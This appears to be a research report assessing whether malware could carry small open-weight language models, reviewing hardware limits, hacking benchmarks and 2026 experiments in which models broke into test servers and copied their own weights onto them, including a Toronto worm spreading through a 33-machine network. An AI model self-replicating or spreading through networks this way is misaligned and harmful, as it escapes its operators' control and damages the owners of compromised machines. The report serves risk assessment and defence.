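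Browsers are spreading models faster than new hardware is. Google's Chrome can download a version of the company's small model, Gemini Nano, and run it on the user's computer. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* says the model is used to summarize web pages, help people write, organize tabs and warn about scams. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* explains that Chrome first tests the graphics processor, then downloads a larger version of the model (such as 4B) or a smaller one (such as 2B). On some computers without suitable graphics, Chrome runs the model on the main processor.

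Google's requirements for the language model in Chrome are a useful guide to what an ordinary computer can run without annoying its owner. Google (2024) asks for either more than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, or 16 gigabytes of main memory and at least four processor cores. The computer also needs an unmetered internet connection, and the developer features that use the model don't work in Chrome on phones. Google required 22 gigabytes of free disk space in 2025 and, according to Ubergizmo (2026), now requires 20, although the installed model takes up only about 4.

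Google requires 16 gigabytes of main memory to run a model of a few billion parameters on the main processor. Malware doesn't have to leave the user as much spare memory, so a considerably larger model could fit on the same machine. But the spare memory keeps the computer responsive, and people notice when their computers become very slow.

9to5Google (2026) reports that Chrome automatically deletes the model file when the disk is nearly full. If users delete the file themselves, Chrome downloads it again unless they turn the feature off. Model files of several gigabytes are therefore becoming common on home and office PCs.

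In principle, malware could use a built-in model instead of carrying its own, as QUIETVAULT did with programmers' AI tools. But Google supplies these models for short jobs such as summaries, and planning a long task is much harder. An attacker also could not control which version a given computer had, or whether it had one.

### The memory shortage

Since 2026, forecasters can no longer assume, as they could for decades, that next year's ordinary computer will have more memory than this year's. AI data centres are buying too much of the supply. In the IDC forecast that Gangwar reported in December, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders account for about half of the available capacity for DRAM, the chips that hold a running model, and NAND, the chips that store files.

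ITPro reported that early in 2026, HP said memory made up around 35% of the cost of building a PC, up from between 15% and 18% a quarter earlier. The research firm Gartner (2026) expected that share to peak at only 23%, but predicted that PCs under $500 would disappear by 2028.

IDC expects fewer and dearer devices for at least another year:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
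| Phones priced below $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Change in average phone price | – | +28.7% | +16.5% |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The 2027 figure for PCs would be the lowest since 2005. IDC's forecasts have changed a good deal, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, predicted a larger fall in phone shipments for 2026 than IDC does now, but IDC has since cut its 2027 estimate by 72 million phones. Third-quarter PC shipments were already 20.1% below the previous year's, partly because sellers had stocked up before prices rose (IDC, *PC Market Woes Continue*, 2026).

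The memory shortage affects malware that carries a model in more than one way. The most direct effect is to slow the growth of memory in the computers people use. Windows runs on more than a billion devices, so even if every PC shipped in 2027 had 32 gigabytes, those PCs would make up less than a quarter of the devices in use. Some new machines may have less memory than the ones they replace. In *Is 2027 the year that 4GB laptops make a comeback?*, Hunt (2026) asked readers whether they would accept laptops with 4 gigabytes, which is too little to run both Windows and a useful model. Hunt was not describing a manufacturer's plan, but the question would have seemed absurd a few years ago.

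The loss of cheap devices pushes average memory the other way. If manufacturers stop making the weakest PCs and phones, the typical new device may have more memory even though fewer people can afford one. In *Think PC prices are bad now?*, Hunt (2026) says rising memory costs are pushing affordable machines out of the market. People priced out will mostly keep the devices they have, so the loss of cheap models should raise the average much more among new devices than among devices in use.

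Gartner expected businesses to keep PCs 15% longer and consumers 20% longer by the end of 2026, and warned that this would make vulnerabilities a greater concern. TechRadar's *RAMageddon* describes a New York bank that cut its planned laptop replacements from about 7,000 a year to around 600 after checking which ones needed replacing. Many of the laptops it kept may be secure, since a company can keep patching a machine as long as its maker supports it. Laptops that are no longer supported become easier to break into, but they don't become better at running a model.

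IDC expects the memory shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028, with new supply going to AI and servers first. Gangwar cites industry sources who think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030. Unless those forecasts are badly wrong, the memory in ordinary computers will grow slowly for the next couple of years. Small models are improving much faster, and a 9B model can improve without needing more memory.

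## How well do small open-weight models do in tests of network intrusion?

Small open-weight models do well on short, well-defined hacking exercises and much worse on tasks with many steps that depend on each other. Spreading through a network takes many such steps, and researchers have hardly tested small models on it.

### What the tests measure

The simplest tests check a single skill, such as analysing software or finding a flaw in a website. Many are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security puzzles in which the solver proves success by finding hidden text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has a set of 70 narrow tasks. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest suit someone with technical experience but little knowledge of security, and the hardest require an expert with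 ten years in the field.

In other tests, a model has to break into one machine. It usually gets a server's address and has to find a vulnerable program on the server and take control. This requires several skills, used one after another, but the test ends as soon as the model has broken in.

The longest tests use a cyber range with several machines. The model has to break into one, use it to reach others and continue until it achieves a set goal.

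Only the multi-machine tests are directly relevant to lateral movement. To move through a network, a model has to keep track of what it found on one machine, work out what that makes possible elsewhere, choose a target and try something else if the attempt fails. Tests on single machines leave most of this out. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) moved from single machines to a simulated company network because attacks there have to combine findings from several computers.

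A model can have every skill an intrusion requires and still fail to use them in the right order. *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a set of multi-stage tests from the security company Irregular, describes this as a common pattern. AISI's results for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, are an example. It roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, then about five months old, on narrow tasks, but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a long cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack in many steps.

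Scores on single-skill tests also depend on spending limits and refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports results on the hard version of Cybench, a set of CTF challenges. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% with a spending cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved everything it agreed to try, but scored only 9.4% because it refused the other 90.6% of attempts. An attacker may be able to remove refusals from an open-weight model, so a score lowered by refusals could understate the model's usefulness to an attacker.

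GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the same Cybench challenges, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTF challenges may be close to saturation, the point at which nearly every strong model solves nearly all of them. The challenges are still informative for small models.

### Single skills

In April 2026, McGrath, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, published *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, which tested models that people can run on their own hardware. A survey that McGrath cites found that only about a quarter of studies in this field had included local or small models.

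McGrath gave six models 100 attempts each at eight exercises on a practice website with deliberate flaws. Five of the models had between 24 and 32 billion parameters, and the sixth had about 87 billion. Each attempt allowed five to ten turns. The best model, with 31 billion parameters, passed 98.5% of its attempts. The worst, with 32 billion, passed 85.4%. The largest model came fourth, behind one with 24 billion, so larger models did not consistently do better within this range.

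These pass rates make the models look more capable than they were. All six models' training data included information about the practice website. In one exercise nearly every run passed, but the models took an easier route to the expected answer and never used the method McGrath meant to test. McGrath also dropped three longer exercises after a 27B model failed all 256 attempts at them. The same model passed 97.5% of its runs on the remaining exercises.

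The final comparison leaves out three smaller models, with 3, 14 and 20 billion parameters. McGrath removed them early on because they couldn't reliably make tool calls, the formatted instructions that a harness carries out. The 20-billion-parameter model was the OpenAI model that PromptLock used.

Smaller models have also done poorly at gaining administrator rights on a Linux computer where they already had ordinary access. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026), unaided models with 7 and 8 billion parameters solved 8% of the cases. A 70B model solved 17%, and GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model from 2024, solved 42%. The test had only 12 cases, so 8% is one case. The small models also date from 2024.

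Hortea and colleagues tested the seven smallest models in any of these studies, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Each had to write code for two narrow tasks that malware might carry out after a break-in. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters almost always failed. Under the most favourable conditions, the 1.5B model nearly always succeeded at each task at least once in five tries. In one setting, it succeeded on the first try only 12% of the time.

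Those successes are not evidence of planning, because the researchers chose the task and the model only had to write one short program for it. It didn't have to decide what to do next or find another machine. Hortea and colleagues find these models too demanding for wide use in present-day malware, and judge them too unreliable to replace instructions that a programmer has written in advance. The unreliability is the more basic problem, since faster computers wouldn't fix it.

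### Breaking into one machine

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and several partner organisations ran a much larger test of break-ins, using 19 models and 300 servers (Luo, Dai and colleagues, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, June 2026). Each server ran one program with a publicly known vulnerability, alongside one secure program on half the servers and three on the other half. The models received only the server's address and had to find the vulnerable program themselves.

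Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Two closed models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, did best. The researchers gave each model three attempts at a server and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. The success rate for a single attempt was therefore lower, perhaps as low as a third of the reported rate.

The smallest model with a published size was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, from April 2025. It broke into 29.3% of the servers with one secure program and 17.3% of those with three. Two older models more than twice its size, from Meta and Alibaba, had success rates between 10.7% and 16%. A 235B model from the Qwen3 family broke into fewer of the servers with one secure program than the 32B model did (21.3%), but more of those with three (25.3%).

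General ability predicted success better than size did. Luo and colleagues compared the models' results with their scores on LiveBench, a general test of language models, and found correlations of 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the busier ones (1 would be a perfect correlation). This suggests that small models will get better at break-ins as their general ability improves, even without specific training.

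The 32B model's score fell 12 percentage points on the busier servers, compared with an average drop of under 3. Smaller models may waste more of their time on programs with no known flaws. But this is only one model, and the 235B model's score went up, so the pattern could be chance.

The study doesn't show how the 32B model would perform on a laptop. Luo and colleagues ran the local models on a server with eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre GPUs, and stopped attempts after a limit such as 40 steps or 40 minutes. In the earlier bug-fixing example, a 40-step job with a 27B model took about 80 minutes on the laptop, so a model that succeeded in the study could have run out of time on ordinary hardware.

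The 10.9% success rate in *Tiny Enough to Break In* came from commodity hardware. The tests differ too much to compare closely, but both suggest that a small model usually fails to break into a machine with a known weakness and sometimes succeeds.

### Long intrusions

A range called The Last Ones is much closer to the problem of lateral movement. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts, and its 32-step attack path would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used it to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

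*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June, averaged step 11. The leading US models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so six and seven times.

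TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 of 32 hasn't necessarily done half the work. The test conditions also favoured the models. They began with access to the network, and the range contained a deliberate route to the goal, had no defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

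Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2, both open-weight models, would fit on an ordinary device. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need 1,400 gigabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. As a mixture-of-experts model, it uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would have to read 52 gigabytes to produce each token. GLM-5.2 is smaller, but the main models in its family have hundreds of billions of parameters and would still need well over 100 gigabytes.

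The amount of text the model must read is also a problem. The evaluators allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. With a 27B model, the graphics card in the earlier example would take about two days to read that many, and the laptop about two months. The real times would be shorter, because much of the text probably repeats from step to step and software can avoid processing it again, but a long intrusion would still be a very heavy job for an office computer.

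Jiang, Wang and colleagues (*RangeFactory*, 2026) tested models on shorter intrusions but far more of them. They built 1,148 simulated networks in which a model has to break into three machines in turn, and gave each of four models one attempt per network. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models which vulnerabilities to use and supplied any necessary passwords, except in the last column, where the models got only the first machine's address and the goal.

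| Model | Broke into the first machine | Broke into all three | All three, with minimal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 4.5% |

Between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that got into the first machine failed later. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a gap between breaking in and keeping an attack going. Success against one machine therefore doesn't establish that a model can succeed against a network.

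It is weaker evidence that the models plan badly, because any chain of tasks is harder to complete than its first task. If GPT-5.6 Luna had broken into each machine 44.3% of the time, independently, it would have completed 8.7% of the chains. It completed 23.5%, so a run that got through the first machine was more likely than average to get through the next. Multiplying a small model's success rate on one machine by itself, as in the earlier example of three tasks at 10.9% each, may therefore underestimate a worm's chances.

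The drop in the last column is more relevant to worms, because a worm in an unfamiliar network would start with little information. Under that condition, even Kimi K3 completed fewer than one chain in six. Raising the number of visible machines from about 7 to 50 lowered success by around 10 percentage points and increased the time per attempt by 71% to 84%.

A typical attempt by Kimi K3 used 138 tool calls and took about 45 minutes. The same number of steps would take more than four and a half hours at two minutes per step, the speed in the laptop example.

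Open-weight models are getting better at long intrusions. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages but never solved a scenario. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model tested by Irregular to solve one. In CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW says six months earlier an open-source model on a long, complex task "would just get lost". The cheaper models XBOW now rates highly include GLM-5.2, so "middle class" refers to price and ability, and these models don't necessarily fit on a laptop.

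### Weak models or weak harnesses?

A low score can mean that the model isn't capable enough or that its harness held it back. If the models are too weak, attackers have to wait for better ones. If the harnesses are the problem, better ones could make models that people have already downloaded more dangerous, and nobody can recall those copies.

Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto worm, lean towards blaming the harness. *Incalmo* (2025) also favours that explanation. It describes a harness that reached its main goals in 37 of 40 test networks, and it reports that the harness mattered more than model size, because smaller models also succeeded in most of the networks. But its example of a smaller model is Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model that runs on Anthropic's servers. Haiku's size is undisclosed and it is described as smaller only relative to Anthropic's other models, so the result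 may not extend to an 8B model on a laptop.

The Linux study has stronger evidence about small models. An 8B model solved 8% of the cases at first and 67% with extra support from the software around it. GPT-4o solved 42% without that support. Testing the 8B model only without the support would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with it on this one skill.

The mixed results for OpenAI's 20B model are another reason for caution. McGrath dropped it because its tool calls were unreliable, but in the Ransomware 3.0 experiment the same model found most of the files on a machine and wrote working code. The tasks were different, but the harness, the software around the model, probably explains part of the contrast. McGrath suspects that the harness may matter more than the model, and partly blames a deliberately minimal harness, with no memory of its own, for the failures on longer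 exercises. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved all the exercises in under ten minutes, but it has both a better harness and a stronger model, so we can't tell which one mattered.

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed attempts by five harnesses to separate the causes of failure. In 42% of them, the model had chosen a sensible approach but lacked a tool or the knowledge to use it, which better engineering could fix. In the other 58%, the model had the tools and knowledge it needed but lost track of how to proceed.

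Better tools would have fixed 68% of failures on web exercises that took one to three steps, but only 21% on a five-machine company network, where an attack took five to ten steps. A harness that supplies better tools should therefore help a model much more with single skills than with lateral movement.

On 104 web exercises, five harnesses scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so even the worst harness with GPT-5 beat the best with GPT-4o. The gap between the best and worst harnesses also narrowed, from 12 points with GPT-4o to 9 with GPT-5. This suggests that a good harness matters most when the model is weak, as it would be for an attacker using a small model.

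Deng and colleagues designed a harness for planning problems, so that progress on long tasks wouldn't depend only on better models. With it, recent closed models took over four of the five machines in the company network, while earlier systems had managed two at most. Nobody seems to have shown a comparable gain on a multi-machine network with a model small enough for a laptop.

UK AISI's tests don't establish whether an open-weight model that stalled partway through a cyber range lacked the skill for the step where it stopped or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it expects that it slightly underestimated them.

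There is fairly strong evidence that harnesses limit how well small models perform single skills. In long intrusions, weak planning probably matters more, but that judgement is based on models far larger than malware could carry. A harness that gives the model more information or asks it to reason for longer also adds to the text that a small device has to process and store.

### How small models usually fail

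Small models often fail before any planning begins. Some can't produce instructions that the harness can read. In the Linux study, small models lacked the background knowledge to use the guidance they received. Hortea and colleagues found that their smallest models mostly wrote code that was invalid or didn't meet the task's requirements. When the 1.5B model failed, its code was more likely to have run.

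The most common failure is poor recovery from errors. The two weakest models in McGrath's final comparison tended to repeat an approach that hadn't worked, even when an error message indicated the problem. In Hortea and colleagues' tests, the 1.5B model could use error messages to repair its code, but the 360M and 500M models gained almost nothing from them. The small model in *Tiny Enough to Break In* had the same weakness. This is a serious problem for malware because the supposed advantage of generating instructions is being able to revise them when something goes wrong.

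Small models also have trouble with tasks that span several exchanges. When Hortea and colleagues split a coding task into a series of connected steps, the models with 360 million and 500 million parameters typically failed between the second and fourth exchange. The 1.5-billion-parameter model usually lasted until the final steps. These steps all went into writing one program, so the same models would be very unlikely to complete an intrusion that takes dozens of steps.

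Larger models also make planning mistakes. In the failures that Deng and colleagues studied, models forgot passwords they had found earlier, committed to one approach too soon, or kept exploring without acting on what they had learned. Small models probably make these mistakes at least as often, and limited memory could make forgetting worse, because a device has to discard or shorten text that is too long to store.

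### Is there a minimum size?

The results don't point to a single minimum size, because the smallest model that works depends on the task.

| Parameters | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Under 300 million | Write one short program | Almost always failed |
| 1.5 billion | Write one short program | Up to 100%, with five tries |
| 7 to 8 billion | Gain administrator rights on one machine | 8% unaided, up to 67% with support |
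| 24 to 32 billion | Simple attacks on a practice website | 85.4% to 98.5% |
| 32 billion | Break into one server | 17.3% to 29.3%, with three tries |
| 2.8 trillion | Complete a 32-step attack on a company network | 1 attempt in 10 |

The tasks and scoring differ from row to row, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they give some idea of how large current models must be to be useful. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters seem too weak to write even short code, at least without further training. Models with 7 or 8 billion can do some useful work on one machine if they have enough support, and at 4 bits they fit on many office laptops. A model with around 30 billion can occasionally break into a server by itself, but it needs a computer with more memory.

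The gap between the last two rows is very large. There appears to be no published result for a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer on a long, multi-machine range, apart from experiments in which models copied themselves through test networks. Kimi K3's score shows that one very large model could sometimes complete a hard range in July 2026. It doesn't show that lateral movement requires trillions of parameters, and a smaller model might do reasonably well on an easier range.

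The figures in the table will also soon be out of date. The 32B model in the Fudan study was more than a year old when the results came out, and the 8B models in the Linux study were even older. Hortea and colleagues tested models only as their makers had released them, without extra training for the task, which might lower the minimum model size. They name heavy quantization, which might raise that minimum, as a question for later work.

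A worm's task also differs from the task in a range. On The Last Ones, the model has to follow a long path to a particular goal, and one step it can't manage ends the attempt. A worm doesn't have to reach any particular machine, so it can skip those it can't break into and try others. A model that would stall early on a range might therefore still spread through a network with many weak machines. But every range has a working route, and a real network may not. Real networks may also have defenders, which The Last Ones lacked, and a small model that repeats its failed attempts would give them many chances to detect it.

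## What happened when models were allowed to copy themselves through test networks?

In two studies from 2026, open-weight models broke into test machines and copied themselves onto them without human help along the way. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in May that a model could copy its own weights from one machine to the next, though it tested only a few machines. In June, the University of Toronto team reported that its worm had spread through most of a 33-machine network, but the worm relied on a model that ran outside the network. Both teams used machines that were far easier to attack than those of a well-run company.

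### Copying the weights

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs at Palisade. In a standard run, a model had to break into a web server, copy its weights and harness there, and start a new copy of itself. The run counted as a success only if the new copy answered queries. Earlier experiments had given models access to the second machine from the start. In one that Air and colleagues cite, a 32B model copied itself in 70% of attempts.

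The researchers planted one easily exploited weakness on each server. Each server held a password that gave full access to the machine, which is rare on real web servers. The model had the target's address in advance, and the target always had enough GPU memory to run the copy.

| Model | Took control of the target | Made a working copy | Made a working copy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
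| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% | 72% |

The Qwen models are open-weight. Claude Opus 4.6 is closed, so it copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead of its own. GPT-5.4, a closed OpenAI model, also copied Qwen3.5-122B, succeeding in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse.

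The paper's headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused. This is reasonable because attackers may be able to remove a model's tendency to refuse, but it makes a large difference for Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target.

The 27B model succeeded in 33% of runs, compared with 19% for a model more than four times its size. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the two models used different harnesses and, with fewer than 50 runs each, the gap could be chance. Comparing the two 35B models is more informative because they are the same size and used the same harness. The older one never produced a working copy. Its successor took control of the target more than twice as often and produced a working copy in 4 of 31 runs.

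Most of the models succeeded less often at copying themselves than at breaking in. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took control of the target in every run but produced a working copy in only 6%. Air and colleagues attribute most late failures to file transfers timing out or the model filling its context window, rather than to a lack of skill. Even a skilled model could run into these limits on an ordinary computer, which has less memory for context and usually a slower connection.

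### From one copy to the next

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make more copies. They took machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had successfully installed itself and had the copy attack a new target. It produced another working copy in 9% of runs. Copies from that second round succeeded in 6% of runs against a third target. (Both figures leave out refusals.)

Each round began from a saved success, so estimating the chance of an unbroken chain requires multiplying the success rates. With rates of 19%, 9% and 6% and one attempt per round, the model would complete all three rounds about once in 1,000 tries.

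Qwen3.6-27B completed an unbroken chain of copies. It started on a rented server in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different weakness each time. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and stopped the experiment after the third copy. Each server already held the address of the next target, so the model didn't have to search for one. This shows that such a chain is possible between real machines in different countries, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

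If a copy succeeds in a third of its attempts, it needs three attempts on average to replace itself and more than three for the worm to grow. How hard that is depends on how many suitable targets it can find. Every copy in Palisade's tests needed a GPU with enough memory for the whole model, plus disk space for the weights, about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B. Air and colleagues didn't test what limits spread outside the laboratory, but they think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers with suitable GPUs that are both reachable and vulnerable.

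Palisade writes in its conclusion that Qwen3.6-27B runs on consumer-grade hardware. This is plausible given the model's size, but all of its reported runs used data-centre GPUs, mostly A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory. Such an A100 reads its memory about 20 times as fast as a recent laptop does. Palisade therefore measured the model's 33% success rate on data-centre GPUs, and the rate on a gaming PC or an office laptop is unknown.

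### A worm on 33 machines

The Toronto team built a simulated company network of Linux and Windows machines and connected devices such as a printer and a camera. In each of 15 trials, Guan and colleagues started the worm on one extra machine with no information about the others and left it alone for seven days. These are the averages:

| What the worm achieved | Machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
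| Found the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

In the middle row, the worm exploited 23.1 of 33 machines, or 70%. The paper instead gives 73.8% of the network, which Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, reported as nearly three-quarters of the machines. The 73.8% appears to be the share of the weaknesses found that the worm went on to exploit, since it matches 23.1 divided by 31.3. A setup error also made one machine impossible to exploit in 10 of the 15 trials, so the worm took over about 71% of the machines that were vulnerable.

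Copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most. The worm could edit its own records, so the team used a separate program to inspect every machine for signs of a break-in and a running copy.

Most individual attempts failed. The paper reports a 44% success rate per exploitation attempt, but this probably counts only attempts in which the worm had already identified the weakness. The paper's results for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The worm reached most of the network because its copies kept trying, making about two attempts per machine in each trial.

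Some machines were much harder to break into than others. The worm compromised one web server on the first attempt in all 15 trials, but compromised two others only once each, after 49 and 54 attempts across all the trials. On the Windows server with the flaw that WannaCry had used, it succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts. WannaCry's ready-made exploit would probably have been more reliable on that server, but would have failed on nearly all the others. The worm could attack many more kinds of machine because it generated its instructions on the spot, but this also made it less reliable on each.

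When the worm found a weakness but couldn't exploit it, the cause was faulty code in 66% of cases. In another 25%, it couldn't pinpoint the flaw on the machine. Guan and colleagues conclude that their model was limited more by imprecision than by poor strategy. In contrast, Deng and colleagues' study of failed attacks found that most failures came from models losing track of how to proceed. The two findings may be compatible, because the Toronto harness was built to keep the model on track, which left less room for planning errors.

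The worm could also use information newer than its model. Three of the machines had vulnerabilities disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given public information about them, the worm gained administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). This is better than its overall record, but new flaws aren't necessarily easier to exploit. For two of the three, the public information included exploit instructions, and at least one flaw was unusually reliable to exploit.

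The test network had no internet access, so the worm got the information in these advisories from material the researchers had stored there, not by reading them online in real time, as Goldman describes. The result still weakens the assumption that a model will gradually become less useful to attackers after its training ends, as people fix the flaws it learned about.

### Five days to reach half the network

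The worm took about five days to reach half the network, while WannaCry became a worldwide emergency within hours. Guan and colleagues explain that each target required hundreds of requests to the model, whereas a traditional worm repeats the same exploit. They expect such worms to spread faster as hardware and models improve.

Infections also increased at a roughly steady rate at first and then slowed, instead of multiplying as they do early in a typical worm outbreak. One likely reason is that new copies didn't add any computing power to run the model. All the copies in the 15 trials shared a fixed pool of 30 GPUs outside the simulated network, or two GPUs per trial.

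The five-day figure could be wrong in either direction for a real attack. According to the paper, it may be optimistic for an attacker who starts with a single machine that can run the model, since the test worm started with the equivalent of several. But a worm that captured many GPUs would have more computing power than the test worm did.

### Whether the worm really carried its model

The main trials didn't test whether the Toronto worm could install its model on infected machines with a suitable GPU. The team didn't have enough GPUs to equip 15 networks running at once, so the worm's model ran on the shared pool. When the worm infected one of the five machines designated as having a GPU, it started more copies of itself, but their reasoning still ran on the pool.

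Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately, with real GPUs attached to those five machines and administrator access provided in advance. The worm installed its model and started a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). It copied itself without the model in 30 of 32. The team blames the difference mainly on the extra work of setting up the model and thinks better engineering could remove much of it.

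The evidence that this worm can carry its own model is weaker than the headline results suggest, because it comes from 32 attempts in which the worm didn't have to break in first. Palisade's experiments partly address this gap, since their copies ran on machines that the models had broken into.

Not every infected device had to run the model, so there is no single minimum device for such a worm, only a need for at least one machine with enough memory that the others can reach. The team's open-weight model, published in 2025, had been quantized to fit on one GPU with 80 gigabytes. The paper calls it small, but withholds its name and parameter count. A card of that size can hold models well above the 30B limit for small models in this report, so the study doesn't show that a model small enough for a laptop could drive the worm. (Anthropic later studied much cheaper household devices.)

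GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory are common worldwide, but probably not in ordinary offices. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that it shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with at least that much memory. They cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each, so most are probably in data centres. Five machines out of 33 with such GPUs would be a lot for a typical company, although a university laboratory or an AI firm might have more.

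### How easy the network was

Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one exploitable weakness. If only one in ten had been vulnerable, the worm could have infected about three machines and would have spent most of its time on the other 30, which it couldn't enter. The trials didn't test how well the worm could find rare targets among well-maintained machines.

The network was also flat, so every machine could reach every other. Many companies divide their networks so that, for example, a compromised printer can't connect to the payroll server. On their website, Guan and colleagues call their network a worst case and say that even basic divisions would substantially limit the worm's reach.

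The machines ran no endpoint detection, antivirus or active firewall software, and nobody was monitoring them, so the worm could fail at about two thirds of its attempts without alerting anyone.

The individual weaknesses in the test networks also occur in real ones, though not on every machine. The team took them from public catalogues of security problems, including 11 from the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Others were poor practices, such as reused passwords and default settings.

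### What the sceptics say

Several outside experts accepted the results but doubted they would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Goldman that AI-driven spreading was a real and growing capability. But he thought the outcome could change dramatically on company networks, which have monitoring, login barriers and other obstacles that the test network lacked.

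In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, called AI systems "unpredictable and clumsy" and said their odd behaviour can set off security defences. The Toronto results fit that description, since many attempts failed because of faulty code. Lahav also expected AI to keep improving.

Critics of the Palisade study emphasized model size more. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that copying a full language model is not like copying a small worm. He thought it was currently infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos, which has unusually strong hacking skills, to copy itself.

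That is surely right about Mythos, but many networks can transfer smaller models. At one gigabit per second, a common speed for an office network, the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B would take about 16 minutes to transfer. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, they would take about 13 hours. A 27B model at 4 bits is about a ninth as large. The stronger objection is that somebody may notice the transfer. O'Reilly considers this an advantage for defenders, but one that will weaken as models shrink.

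Watkins also described the Palisade agents as performing "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Both were mainly responding to the idea of an AI escaping by its own choice, which the experiment didn't test because the researchers had instructed the models to copy themselves. This report is concerned with the kind of malware Casanova-Mazet describes.

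Some outside experts reacted more strongly. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the Toronto worm was "bigger than Mythos". McGraw reasoned that models anyone can download are now good enough to direct a worm, so controlling access to the strongest model no longer prevents this kind of attack. David Lie, another Toronto professor, called the study a "wake-up call" in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Lie didn't help build the worm but reviewed the paper and is thanked in its acknowledgements, so this opinion isn't fully independent. Lie also pointed out that defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses.

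### How the researchers reply

Neither team disputes the main limits of its experiment. Air and colleagues say that their targets lacked the defences of real systems, and that their contribution is to show models copying themselves after a break-in. They put more weight on the rise in success rates, from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later, and they expect open-weight models to keep improving too. The rise is striking, but it was measured on a single easy target, using models whose weights are far too closely guarded for malware to carry.

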